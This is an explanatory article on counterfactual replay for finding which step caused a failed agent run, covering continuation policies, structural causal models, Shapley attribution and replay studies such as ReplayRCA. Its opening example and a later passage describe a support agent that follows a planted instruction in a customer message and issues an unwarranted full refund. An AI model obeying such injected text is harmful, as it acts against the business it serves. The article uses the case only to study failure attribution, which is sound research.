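# What an agent does after a counterfactual change: the choice of continuation policy in replayed trajectories

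## What is replayed, and why does someone have to choose what happens next?

Counterfactual replay is a method for finding out which step in a series of decisions caused the result. An investigator takes the record of a finished run, replaces the action at one step with a different one, and plays the run again from there. If the bad result disappears, the changed step looks responsible for it. The idea is older than computers. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) notes that a malpractice claim has to show that the patient's injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach in the standard of care. Engineers now apply the same test to software agents built on language models, which work through a task in many steps and leave a full log when they fail.

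Reading the log is often not enough to identify the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier, but a reader would naturally suspect it first. Language models also do poorly at identifying the responsible step from such logs. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14 per cent on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark.

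The subject is blame for one finished run, not how agents learn, but most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error. Reinforcement learning also credits actions with results, but it does so to determine which behaviour training should strengthen. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) make the same distinction in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, where they study accountability and leave the agent's learning aside.

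### Runs, states and policies

A driver with a flight to catch leaves home at seven and joins the motorway. She hears on the radio that there is a jam ahead, so she turns off at the next exit. The country road is slow, she parks in the cheap car park far from the terminal, and she misses the flight.

Her morning is a trajectory, or run: the recorded sequence of states, actions and outcome,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T;\ y).$$

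A state $s_t$ is everything about the situation at step $t$ that affects what happens next, here including the time, her position and the traffic. For a language-model agent, Shah takes the state to be the model's exact input: its standing instructions, tool descriptions and the whole message history. An action $a_t$ is what the agent does in that state. The outcome $y$ is a number that scores the run, here 1 if she catches the flight and 0 if she misses it. In reinforcement learning, it is usually the sum of the rewards collected during the run.

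A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to reinforcement learning, describes policies as either deterministic or random and writes the random kind as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, meaning that the action is drawn from probabilities that depend on the state. The driver's policy is to take the next exit if the radio reports a jam and otherwise to stay on the motorway. The replacement action, $a'_t$, is the action an investigator substitutes for the recorded $a_t$.

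The surroundings have their own rule, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such problems, consists of this rule, the possible states and actions, and the rewards.

### The three steps of a replay

An investigator begins by restoring the state just before the step under examination, which is not trivial, even for software. Shah records every source of randomness in a run, but language models on shared servers can give different outputs for the same input even at the setting that should remove all randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups its requests. Shah therefore reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones rather than promising exact reproduction. A single model on a local machine with a fixed random seed did replay exactly. Tools with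 real side effects are another obstacle, and Shah's demonstrations use mock tools.

Nobody can return a patient to an earlier state, so Oberst and Sontag replay treatments inside a statistical model learned from records. Their own experiment shows how such replays can mislead. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients and withheld blood glucose and diabetes from the model. For about a tenth of the patients, all of whom had died, replays under a different treatment policy mostly ended in survival, even though that policy was actually worse than the original. In the case they examine closely, the different policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, which the model could not account for.

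With the state restored, the investigator changes the action, and then continues the run to its end. The continuation is where the trouble starts.

Suppose the replacement action is to leave home at half past six, when the motorway is clear and the radio reports no jam. The next recorded action is to turn off at the exit, but the driver did that because she heard about a jam, so someone has to decide whether she still does it in the changed run. If the replacement action is instead to take the train, she cannot turn off at the exit at all. The log records one action for each state the original run passed through and none for any other state, and a changed run may spend all its remaining steps in states the log doesn't cover.

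Even an investigator who knew exactly what the driver would have done on the train could still want to know what a careful traveller would have done from the same start. The actions after the change are part of the question, so whoever asks it has to supply a continuation policy, which chooses every action after the changed step. Four continuation policies are in common use.

- *Own-policy continuation*: the agent reacts to the new situation with its unchanged policy. With no jam on the radio, the driver stays on the motorway.
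- *Recorded continuation*: the later actions stay what they were in the recorded run. She turns off at the exit, jam or no jam.
- *Optimal continuation*: every later action is the best available. She takes the fastest road and parks beside the terminal.
- *Default continuation*: a fixed reference policy takes over, such as doing nothing or, in medicine, giving no further treatment. Some authors call it a null policy.

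### Values that carry their continuation with them

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for how good a situation is, and both depend on what comes afterwards. Write $c$ for the continuation policy. The state value is the expected outcome from state $s$ when $c$ chooses every action from there on:

$$V^{c}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y \mid s_t = s;\ a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots \text{ chosen by } c\,\right].$$

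The action value is the expected outcome when the agent first takes action $a$, which need not be one that $c$ would choose, and $c$ takes over from the next step:

$$Q^{c}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a;\ a_{t+1}, a_{t+2}, \dots \text{ chosen by } c\,\right].$$

The superscript on $Q$ should stay because it identifies the policy the agent follows after the action. OpenAI defines $Q^{\pi}$ for an agent that afterwards follows its own policy $\pi$, and $Q^{*}$ for one that follows the best policy. The same action in the same state can have a high $Q^{*}$ and a low $Q^{\pi}$. For example, leaving early is worth a lot to someone who then drives well. In recorded continuation, $c$ is an unusual policy that depends only on the step number and takes actions $a_{t+1}, a_{t+2}, \dots$ whatever the state. Advantage and regret, two standard measures of how good a single action was,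 are differences between such values.

### Two other choices that look like this one

The continuation policy is easy to confuse with the replacement action and with the rule for judging one step from the results of many replays. Published methods tend to fix all three together under one name.

Shah's basic method replaces the action at the examined step with a fresh draw from the agent's own policy, so the replacement may be the original action again. The agent's own policy also generates the continuation. The method attributes the failure to the latest step at which the redraw still has an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. In *CausalFlow* (2026), by contrast, a language model given the failure report proposes $K$ lightly edited corrections of a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success.

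Under that last rule, whatever the choice of continuation, proposing more corrections can add to the steps blamed but never remove one. If each corrected run had a one-in-ten chance of ending well by luck, five independent tries would lead us to blame a harmless step about 41 per cent of the time. Two investigators who agree on the continuation can therefore still blame different steps.

Some methods do not fit neatly into one category. Shah's software also lets the user swap in another model from some step onward, which changes both the action and the continuation. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) searches for the best alternative run that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ actions. The method substitutes the best alternative at the steps it changes and keeps the recorded action at the rest. A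 small $k$ gives something close to recorded continuation, and a $k$ equal to the number of steps makes the whole run optimal.

### The same luck or new luck

Investigators also have to decide how to handle chance events. Suppose the driver takes the train, and they need to settle whether it runs on time. If they want to know what would happen on mornings like hers, they can draw the answer at random, based on how trains on that line usually run. If they want to know what would have happened on that particular morning, they can use how the trains actually ran that day.

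*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a braking car to distinguish a question about the future, "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?", from one about an event whose result is already known, "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" Strictly speaking, only the second kind is counterfactual, though many authors use the word for both. The values $V^{c}$ and $Q^{c}$ are averages over fresh draws.

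Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) proved in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that same-chance answers, averaged over all the runs that a correct model generates, equal the fresh-draw answer. Someone who wants an agent's average performance can therefore use either. But blame concerns a single run, where the two answers can differ completely. Buesing and colleagues also note that one can combine the two methods by keeping the chance events of the surroundings and redrawing only the agent's own randomness, so that the traffic stays the same and the driver decides again.

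Shah's replays use fresh random draws throughout. Using matched random numbers in the original and changed runs would better isolate a step's direct effect, but Shah leaves this for later because matching them is hard once the language model has received different text in the two runs.

### Structural causal models

Keeping the same luck requires more than the probabilities of a decision process. If these give the train a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time, we cannot tell from them whether this morning was one of the 90 or one of the 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the general point that the process supplies the distribution of the next state after a different action, but no way to infer which state would have followed.

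A structural causal model supplies the means by splitting every event into luck and a fixed rule:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t).$$

Here $U_t$ is all the randomness in step $t$, so $f$ is deterministic. Buesing and colleagues give the example of Alice, who had two job offers, took the better-paid one and regrets it. $U$ is everything about the two companies that she could neither see nor change, such as the working conditions. A same-chance replay first infers $U$ from what happened, then changes the action, then runs $f$ forward with the inferred $U$. In Alice's case, the evidence for $U$ is her month at the company and what a friend told her about the other one. If no action is changed, a same-chance replay reproduces the record exactly, while a replay with fresh draws can still end differently.

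The difficulty is that many models fit the same decision process. Oberst and Sontag give a small example with four possible outcomes:

| Probability of outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| after the replacement action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

We can represent chance as a single number $u$ between 0 and 1 and lay the outcomes end to end along that interval, each as long as its probability. The recorded outcome was 2, so $u$ lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the replacement action, the same $u$ gives outcome 3 if the outcomes are laid out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders reproduce every probability in the table, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If only outcome 4 is good, the recorded action is to blame under the second order but not under the first, because there the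 replacement would also have led to a bad outcome.

Oberst and Sontag respond with an assumption that they call counterfactual stability: the outcome may switch from the observed $i$ to some other $j$ only if the replacement action raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. This excludes outcome 3 in the example, which became less likely while outcome 2 stayed level. They then propose a model that always meets the condition, the Gumbel-max model:

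$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\ \{\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s}\}.$$

Each possible next state gets a score, which is its log-probability plus a random bonus drawn from a Gumbel distribution (bell-shaped but lopsided), and the state with the highest score happens next. A replay draws bonuses that are consistent with the record, keeps them, and recomputes the scores with the new probabilities. For the table, this gives a third answer from the same probabilities, with about a 77 per cent chance that outcome 2 would have happened anyway and a 23 per cent chance of outcome 4.

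The Gumbel-max model has become the usual assumption, mostly because it works with any discrete probabilities and is easy to sample from. Triantafyllou and colleagues use it in their experiments but warn that the choice of model can strongly affect claims about causes. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, built a three-state case where it gives a strange result. The recorded step could have led to state 2 but didn't, yet the model raises the probability of state 2 in the changed run from 0.60 to 0.65. They prefer to compute the lowest and highest probability across all compatible models. With no further assumptions, those bounds are 0 and 1 in this case, so they rule nothing out. With stability and a second condition that forbids the strange result, both bounds are 0.60.

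Even that assumes the probabilities are right. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) widens the bounds to allow for probabilities estimated from limited data. In its sepsis example, changing the dose saves the patient under the best estimate, but under another estimate also consistent with the data, the patient's condition worsens whatever the dose.

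## How can one short run receive four different verdicts?

A small invented example shows how far the continuation policy alone can move the blame. A shop's software agent handles a refund request in at most two steps. At step 1, it can skip the shop's policy document, read it, or hand the case to a person. Handing over ends the run with a score of 5. Otherwise the agent settles the refund at step 2, and the score depends on both steps:

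| Step 1 | Step 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| skip the document | guess the amount | 0 |
| skip the document | ask a colleague | 6 |
| read the document | apply the policy | 10 |
| read the document | use an old template | 0 |
| read the document | guess the amount | 3 |
| read the document | ask a colleague | 6 |

In the recorded run, the agent skipped the document, guessed and scored 0. It would have scored 10 by reading and applying the document, so the shortfall is 10 points.

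The agent never read the document, so we also need to know what it would have done afterwards. This agent habitually fills in the old template after reading. The default policy skips the document and asks a colleague, and it would also ask a colleague after reading. Nothing in the example is random, so it makes no difference whether a replay reuses the original random draws or makes new ones.

### What each first action is worth

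The table gives the action value $Q^{c}(s_0, a)$ of each first action, with the continuation policy $c$ at the top of the column.

| Action at step 1 | Own policy | Recorded | Optimal | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skip (taken) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| read | 0 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| hand over | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After skipping, the agent's own policy guesses, which scores 0. Recorded continuation also scores 0 because the recorded second action was that same guess. The best action after skipping is to ask a colleague, which scores 6, and the default policy happens to do the same.

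The row for reading has four different entries. Under its own policy, the agent reads the document, uses the old template and scores 0. Recorded continuation makes it guess again, which scores 3 now that it has read the document. Optimal continuation applies the policy and scores 10, and the default policy asks a colleague and scores 6. If the agent could not guess after reading, the cell for recorded continuation would be empty, just as the driver cannot take the motorway exit once she is on the train.

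Handing over ends the run, so there is nothing to continue and the score is 5 in every column.

### Four verdicts on step 1

To judge step 1, take the best alternative in a column and subtract the value of skipping in the same column.

- Own policy: 5 − 0 = 5. The agent should have handed the case over.
- Recorded: 5 − 0 = 5. Again, it should have handed over.
- Optimal: 10 − 6 = 4. It should have read the document.
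- Default: 6 − 6 = 0. Skipping was no fault, since reading would only have tied with it.

The first two continuations give the same charge and remedy but different values for reading. Compared with skipping, reading gains 0, 3, 4 and 0 points in the order of the columns, and handing over gains 5, 5, −1 and −1, so no two continuations give the same pair of numbers. If the shop had nobody to hand cases to, the charge against step 1 would fall to 0 under the agent's own policy and to 3 under recorded continuation.

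The gap between 0 and 3 comes from the agent's reaction to the document. Reading the document gains 3 points if the agent guesses as before, but the template habit cancels that gain. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) formally defines this kind of split, between the effect that passes through agents' later actions and the effect that passes through the states.

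Real agents make better use of what they read than the invented agent does. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office in which language-model agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. They asked 13 other models to repair 62 failed runs by changing one action in each. The original agent then continued under its own policy. Corrections that made the agent read something it had skipped raised its success rate by 41 points on average, compared with 46 points for corrections that redid the faulty operation directly. The two kinds of correction went to different runs, so the comparison is rough, but reading clearly helped. Canale and Soulis also describe nearly the same case as the invented one, in which an agent skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. They accept either step as an answer because the run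 may be repairable at both.

### Why everyone agrees about step 2

After skipping, the agent could guess for 0 or ask a colleague for 6. The guess therefore lost 6 points, and it lost 6 under all four continuations because no action follows it. At the last decision $T-1$, the action value is just

$$Q^{c}(s_{T-1}, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y \mid s_{T-1},\ a_{T-1} = a\,\right],$$

and $c$ has dropped out of the right-hand side.

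Medical statisticians rely on this when they work out the best sequence of treatments for a patient whose condition changes. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, start from the last treatment decision, where the value of a treatment is the expected outcome given only the patient's history. They then move back one stage at a time. At each earlier stage, the value of a treatment also depends on which rule the doctors follow later.

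So the choice of continuation matters only for steps with decisions after them. In a two-step run, that is just the first step. In the failed runs in *ReplayRCA*, which average 66 steps, it is nearly every step.

### The mistake of continuing only one side well

A reader of the refund run's log might blame two steps for a total of 16 lost points, although the run fell only 10 points short. The agent scored 0. If it had read the document, it could have applied the policy and scored 10, so the reader blames skipping the document for a loss of 10 points. If it had asked a colleague at step 2 instead of guessing, it could have scored 6, so the reader blames the guess for another 6.

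The trouble is in the first comparison. It sets a run with a good first step and a good second step against a run in which both were bad, and charges the whole difference to the first step. We can split the difference into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q^{*}(s_0,\text{read}) - y}_{10} \;=\; \underbrace{Q^{*}(s_0,\text{read}) - Q^{*}(s_0,\text{skip})}_{4} \;+\; \underbrace{Q^{*}(s_0,\text{skip}) - y}_{6}.$$

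The agent lost 4 by skipping and 6 by guessing afterwards, and the reader of the log counts the 6 again at step 2. This repeated counting gets worse in longer runs. If nothing is random and the reader substitutes the best action at every step, a loss at the tenth step counts ten times, once at its own step and once at each of the nine steps before it.

One quick check for this mistake is to replace an action with itself. Replacing "skip" with "skip" changes nothing, so the effect should be zero. But if we continue optimally after the replacement and compare the result with the recorded 0, the effect is 6.

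The remedy is to give both sides of the comparison (both arms, in the language of experiments) the same continuation:

$$\text{effect of replacing } a_t \text{ with } a'_t \;=\; Q^{c}(s_t, a'_t) - Q^{c}(s_t, a_t).$$

Replacing an action with itself then gives zero whatever $c$ is. The 10 is the number of points the agent could still have won when it started, not the number it loses by skipping the document.

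The statisticians' definitions include this rule. Wang and Tom present one effect in which the patient gets no treatment in either arm after the stage in question, and another in which the patient gets the best later treatment in both arms. They also point out that the same rule can lead to different treatments in the two arms, because the patient's condition may differ by then. In the refund example, under optimal continuation, the agent asks a colleague in one arm and applies the policy in the other. Only recorded continuation requires the later actions themselves to match.

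### Blame can add up to too much for another reason

The charges can add up to more than the shortfall even when nobody has mixed two continuations. With the agent's own policy in both arms, the charges are 5 and 6, which total 11. With optimal continuation in both arms, they are 4 and 6, which total exactly the shortfall of 10. This is consistent with how *Recent advances in doubly-robust weighted ordinary least squares techniques* (2025) writes a patient's outcome in terms of the losses at each stage.

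Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied the same problem for teams. They call a method valid if it never assigns more blame than the team's total shortfall. One simple method, which is not valid, blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone while its teammates kept their policies. If we treat the two steps of the refund run as two teammates, this method gives the 5 and 6 above. The amounts overlap because either step could have made up part of the shortfall without the other.

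Real failures can have the same kind of overlap. *PivotOPD* (2026) examines 72 failed runs of a small language model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks, where a program can compute the best next action. Correcting the first pivotal mistake raised success on replay from 8 to 59 per cent. Leaving the mistake in place but forcing the best action on the next two turns raised it to 58 per cent. The two gains, 51 and 50 points, should not be added together, because only 92 points were available.

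### What published definitions assume

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Who&When benchmark, on which models rarely find the responsible step. To separate the mistakes that caused a failure from the harmless ones, Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it turns the recorded failure into a success, with the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This compares the recorded run with a corrected run in which every later action is right. Almost any mistake therefore passes the test, provided the task was still solvable at that point. They blame the earliest mistake that passes.

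*Who Broke the System?* (2026) also looks for the earliest decisive step, but its agents continue "under the same policies" after the correction. Suppose a score of 6 or more counts as success in the refund run. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 1 is decisive, because the agent could read the document and then apply it correctly. Under the definition in *Who Broke the System?*, the agent reads the document, uses its template and still fails, so step 2 is decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets execution "unfold accordingly" after the correction, which fits either definition.

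Often nobody runs the experiments that could settle what a loosely worded definition means. Three experts produced the Who&When labels by reading logs for about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that the automated judge in *Who Broke the System?* also reasons from the log without running the changed trajectory. Two such judges may disagree because they assumed different continuations, but we can't tell from their labels whether they did.

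### Why the recorded score is a poor second arm

In the refund example, an investigator who uses own-policy continuation can safely compare the result with the recorded 0, because the agent would skip, guess and score 0 every time. A real language-model agent might do better on a second try without any correction. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures of multi-agent systems on web tasks and reran the tasks from the start. The original failure came back in only 68 per cent of the reruns. When they held the recorded steps fixed up to a chosen point and reran only the rest, it came back in 81 per cent. A success after a correction may therefore be partly luck, and we can't measure how much from the recorded failure alone.

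Canale and Soulis deal with this by running the second arm as well. They restore the state before step $t$, put the agent's original action back and let the agent continue, which is a placebo replay. Their score is the difference between two success rates, each over $k = 5$ continuations:

$$\hat\rho(t, a'_t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(t, a'_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

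The agent succeeded in 28 per cent of runs that replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step. Anyone who compared these runs with the recorded failures would have counted every success as a repair. Measured against the placebo, the effect was −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero given sampling noise.

The placebo can also show that a correction does harm. In one late-delivery case, the agent had refunded the right amounts but sent a faulty e-mail to the customer. One of the models identified the last refund as the error and changed its amount, and all five continuations failed. In the placebo, which kept the original refund, three of five continuations succeeded, so the correction lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. A comparison with only the recorded failure would have suggested that the correction had no effect.

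Another reason to run both arms is that a restored copy may not continue as the original run did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another. They differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time, because the saved state left out the position of the random-number generator. The final grades happened to match in every case. Starting both arms from the same restored copy makes the comparison between them fair, but only a separate check against the original run can show that the copy continues as that run did.

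## What does a replay show if the agent keeps its own policy?

With own-policy continuation, the same agent deals with the consequences of the changed step, and the expected result is the action value $Q^{\pi}(s_t, a'_t)$. Subtracting the recorded outcome gives the total counterfactual effect:

$$\text{total counterfactual effect} = Q^{\pi}(s_t, a'_t) - y.$$

A positive number means that this agent, acting as it usually does, would have done better on average after the change. For software agents, keeping the agent's own policy is the easiest continuation to run, because the investigator usually still has the agent and doesn't need to work out the best way to play the remaining steps or check whether the old actions still fit the new situation. The drawback is that a language-model agent acts partly at random. After a change to one step, it makes all its later choices afresh and may repeat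 the corrected mistake.

### Redrawing a single step

Shah's software offers five ways to change a run at a chosen step:

- draw the agent's action again from its unchanged policy
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the message history that the agent sees
- swap in a different model from that step onward

In the run with the planted refund instruction, deleting the instruction from the history would test whether the agent would have refunded the customer without it. Forcing the agent to refuse would test the effect of the decision to refund.

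Shah's attribution relies on redrawing each step several times. The software reports the share of these reruns that end badly, with a Wilson interval, and compares it with the recorded failure. If 8 of 20 reruns end badly, for example, the 95 per cent interval runs from 22 to 61 per cent.

Redrawing is convenient because nobody needs to know the right action. But a redraw can reveal only mistakes that the agent sometimes avoids, so it is least informative about the failures that the agent repeats most reliably. The agent in the refund example always skips the document and then always guesses, so redrawing either step changes nothing, even though handing the case over or asking a colleague would have helped.

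### Why an irrelevant step can look guilty

Suppose the refund agent still always skips the document, but then asks a colleague in 30 per cent of runs and guesses in the other 70 per cent. It guessed in the recorded run. A score of 5 or more counts as success.

If we redraw step 2, 30 per cent of the replays succeed. If we redraw step 1, the agent skips the document again, but the success rate is also 30 per cent because the agent then makes a new choice at step 2. Step 1 therefore seems to matter as much as step 2, although its action never changed.

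Shah points out that this happens whenever a random agent runs forward from an early step. Redrawing any step before the decisive one also redraws the decisive one, so we cannot identify the step that caused the failure from the size of an effect. Replays that start after the decisive step keep the bad choice and still fail. Shah's rule therefore picks the latest step with a detectable effect, the point of commitment, which here is step 2.

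The effect at step $t$ is $V^{\pi}(s_t) - y$, the agent's chance of success just before the step minus the recorded outcome, 0. The latest-step rule finds the last state from which the agent still had a detectable chance of success, which may not be where it lost most of that chance. Suppose the chance is 90 per cent before step 3, 10 per cent after it and zero after step 8. The rule attributes the failure to step 8, which lowered the chance by 10 percentage points, rather than to step 3, which lowered it by 80.

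The answer also depends on the number of reruns. Shah computes the interval for the effect by bootstrap, resampling the reruns many times. In the simplest version, a 95 per cent interval excludes zero only if at least four reruns succeed. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of recovering from a late step, 20 reruns will produce at least four successes about 2 per cent of the time, and 100 reruns about 74 per cent of the time. More reruns can therefore move the blame to a later step.

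A placebo replay deals with the re-rolling more directly. For the less predictable refund agent it gives:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| success after a redraw | 30% | 30% |
| success after replaying the original action | 30% | 0% |
| difference, in percentage points | 0 | 30 |

Both arms resample everything that comes later, so the effect of luck in those later steps cancels out. The difference between the arms is $V^{\pi}(s_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$, which is zero at any step where the agent's choice doesn't affect the outcome. In the run where the agent loses its chances at steps 3 and 8, the difference would be 80 points at step 3 and 10 points at step 8. This comparison requires roughly twice as many reruns.

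### The earliest step or the latest?

For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues instead name the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. Their definition lets the later actions be correct as well, but an investigator can apply the same earliest-step rule with own-policy continuation. The original refund agent never varies, so we have to force the replacement actions. Handing the case over at step 1 scores 5, and asking a colleague at step 2 scores 6. Both count as successes, so the earliest-step rule gives step 1 and the latest-step rule gives step 2. If success required a score of 6, handing over would no longer be enough and reading the document would still lead to the old template, so both rules would give step 2.

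Canale and Soulis's late-delivery case shows a similar pattern. The agent sent the faulty e-mail at step 43 of 44, and nine of the 13 models corrected it. All five continuations succeeded for seven of those models and four of five for the other two, compared with one of five for the placebo at step 43. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, after which three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. If we take both repairs at face value, the earliest-step rule selects step 34 or earlier, and the latest-step rule selects step 43. But the difference between three successes and none could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17), and the difference between five and one is borderline (p = 0.048). Five continuations are too few to judge a single run, though they are enough for an average over many runs.

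Luck is a particular problem for the earliest-step rule, because a replay from an early step resamples nearly the whole run. Canale and Soulis's placebo succeeded 28 per cent of the time at random steps. If every step had that chance of success, an investigator who replayed once from each step, starting with the first, would get a lucky success within five steps about 80 per cent of the time.

Models that only read the log tend to err in the other direction. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Do, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page. The failed recovery attempts that follow look worse than the click, so a method that scores each step separately may identify one of them as the mistake. The paper's method uses the internal activations of a small language model as it processes the log, and passes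 part of a later step's suspicion score back to the earlier steps on which that step draws.

This improved the match with the Who&When labels. It found the labelled step in 48 per cent of runs from automatically generated agent systems and 34 per cent of runs from a hand-built one. When Do and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' three original methods with GPT-4o, the best results were 22 and 14 per cent. The test sets are small, with 63 and 29 runs. The scores measure agreement with human labels, not with replays.

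### Two mistakes that cause a failure only together

The refund run failed because the agent made two mistakes, and correcting either one would have prevented the failure. Naming a single step as the cause leaves out the other mistake. Shah tests a remedy on a synthetic three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps, which we can call steps 1 and 2, both go wrong. Shah gives the exact total effect as $1 - q^2 = 0.91$, which implies that each of these two steps goes wrong with probability $q = 0.3$ when the software redraws it.

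Redrawing step 1 resamples both mistakes, so the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing step 2 alone lowers the chance from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing everything lowers the chance by only 0.91.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, avoids this. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of a bad outcome when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. Here $v$ is 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with either one held and 1 with both. We can hold the steps in two different orders, and the share of step 1 is the average of what it adds in each:

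$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\,\big] = 0.455.$$

Step 2 has the same share, and the two add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated the two shares at 0.44 and 0.45 and gave almost nothing to the irrelevant third step. Its estimates added up to 0.909. If the original refund run were analyzed with the best corrections instead of redraws, the two steps would each get half.

This method departs from pure own-policy continuation. To compute $v$ with only step 2 held, the software redraws step 1 and then inserts the recorded action at step 2, regardless of where step 1 led. That does no harm in the synthetic model, but in a real run the recorded action may make no sense, since the refund agent, for example, cannot guess an amount after it has handed the case over.

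The Shapley value also needs many reruns. Shah estimates it from random orders of the steps because the number of possible sets doubles with each added step. For a run of 66 steps, 100 orders with five reruns per set would take about 33,000 reruns, compared with 330 for redrawing each step five times. Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations in their whole study.

Shah validated both estimates only on synthetic models. The right answer is known for these models, but they are far simpler than a real agent's run.

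### Thirteen models try to repair 62 failures

Canale and Soulis wanted failures that the agent would not escape by luck. They kept a run only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts. They also replayed each run from just before the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, and dropped the run if more than 20 per cent of these replays succeeded. In the 62 remaining runs, an average of 3.5 per cent of replays succeeded. The placebo replays from random steps succeeded far more often, probably because many of them began before the agent had made its mistake.

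Each diagnosing model received the full log and was told that the run had failed, but not why. The software discarded or shortened any free text in the model's one replacement action, so the model could not use it to pass advice to the agent. Before each replay, the software re-executed the recorded actions and checked that every tool returned exactly the same result. After the replay, a program scored the outcome from the final state of the simulated company, without using a language model.

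The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, with a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 63. The lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3 points, or by 47.4 points when Canale and Soulis let it reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. For five of the failures, every continuation still failed, whichever model was used. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action cannot repair.

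Canale and Soulis also tested the shortcut of always naming the last step, which works well on older benchmarks. They cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which this answer agrees with 67 to 96 per cent of the labels on those benchmarks. To test the shortcut under replay, Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol act at the last step of every run but let it choose the action. Its score fell by 17.1 points (interval 6 to 28), from 45.2 to 28.1. The placebo cannot explain the loss, because replaying the last action always reproduces the failure.

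The last step was still the right place to repair some failures. When models chose it themselves, 90 per cent of the continuations succeeded. Most of these runs were missing only one action at the end, so the figure doesn't show how well a last-step repair would work in other runs.

Choosing the same step as other models is also different from repairing the run. Canale and Soulis scored each model on how often it chose the step that most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on that measure, at 87 per cent, but eighth on repairs. A single diagnosis is not very stable either. GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74 per cent of the time when asked twice about the same runs.

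These results depend on the agents that continue the runs, and all were small models. One, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. A stronger agent might make better use of an early correction, or recover without one. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which usually succeeds at these tasks, but 210 first attempts yielded only three repeated failures. All three runs succeeded in at least 60 per cent of placebo replays, so none qualified.

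### How other replay methods differ

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replays to produce training labels. An analyser model receives the failed run, the error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction, and the system re-simulates the rest of the run. If the run still fails, the analyser moves on to the next step. The first correction that leads to success supplies the label.

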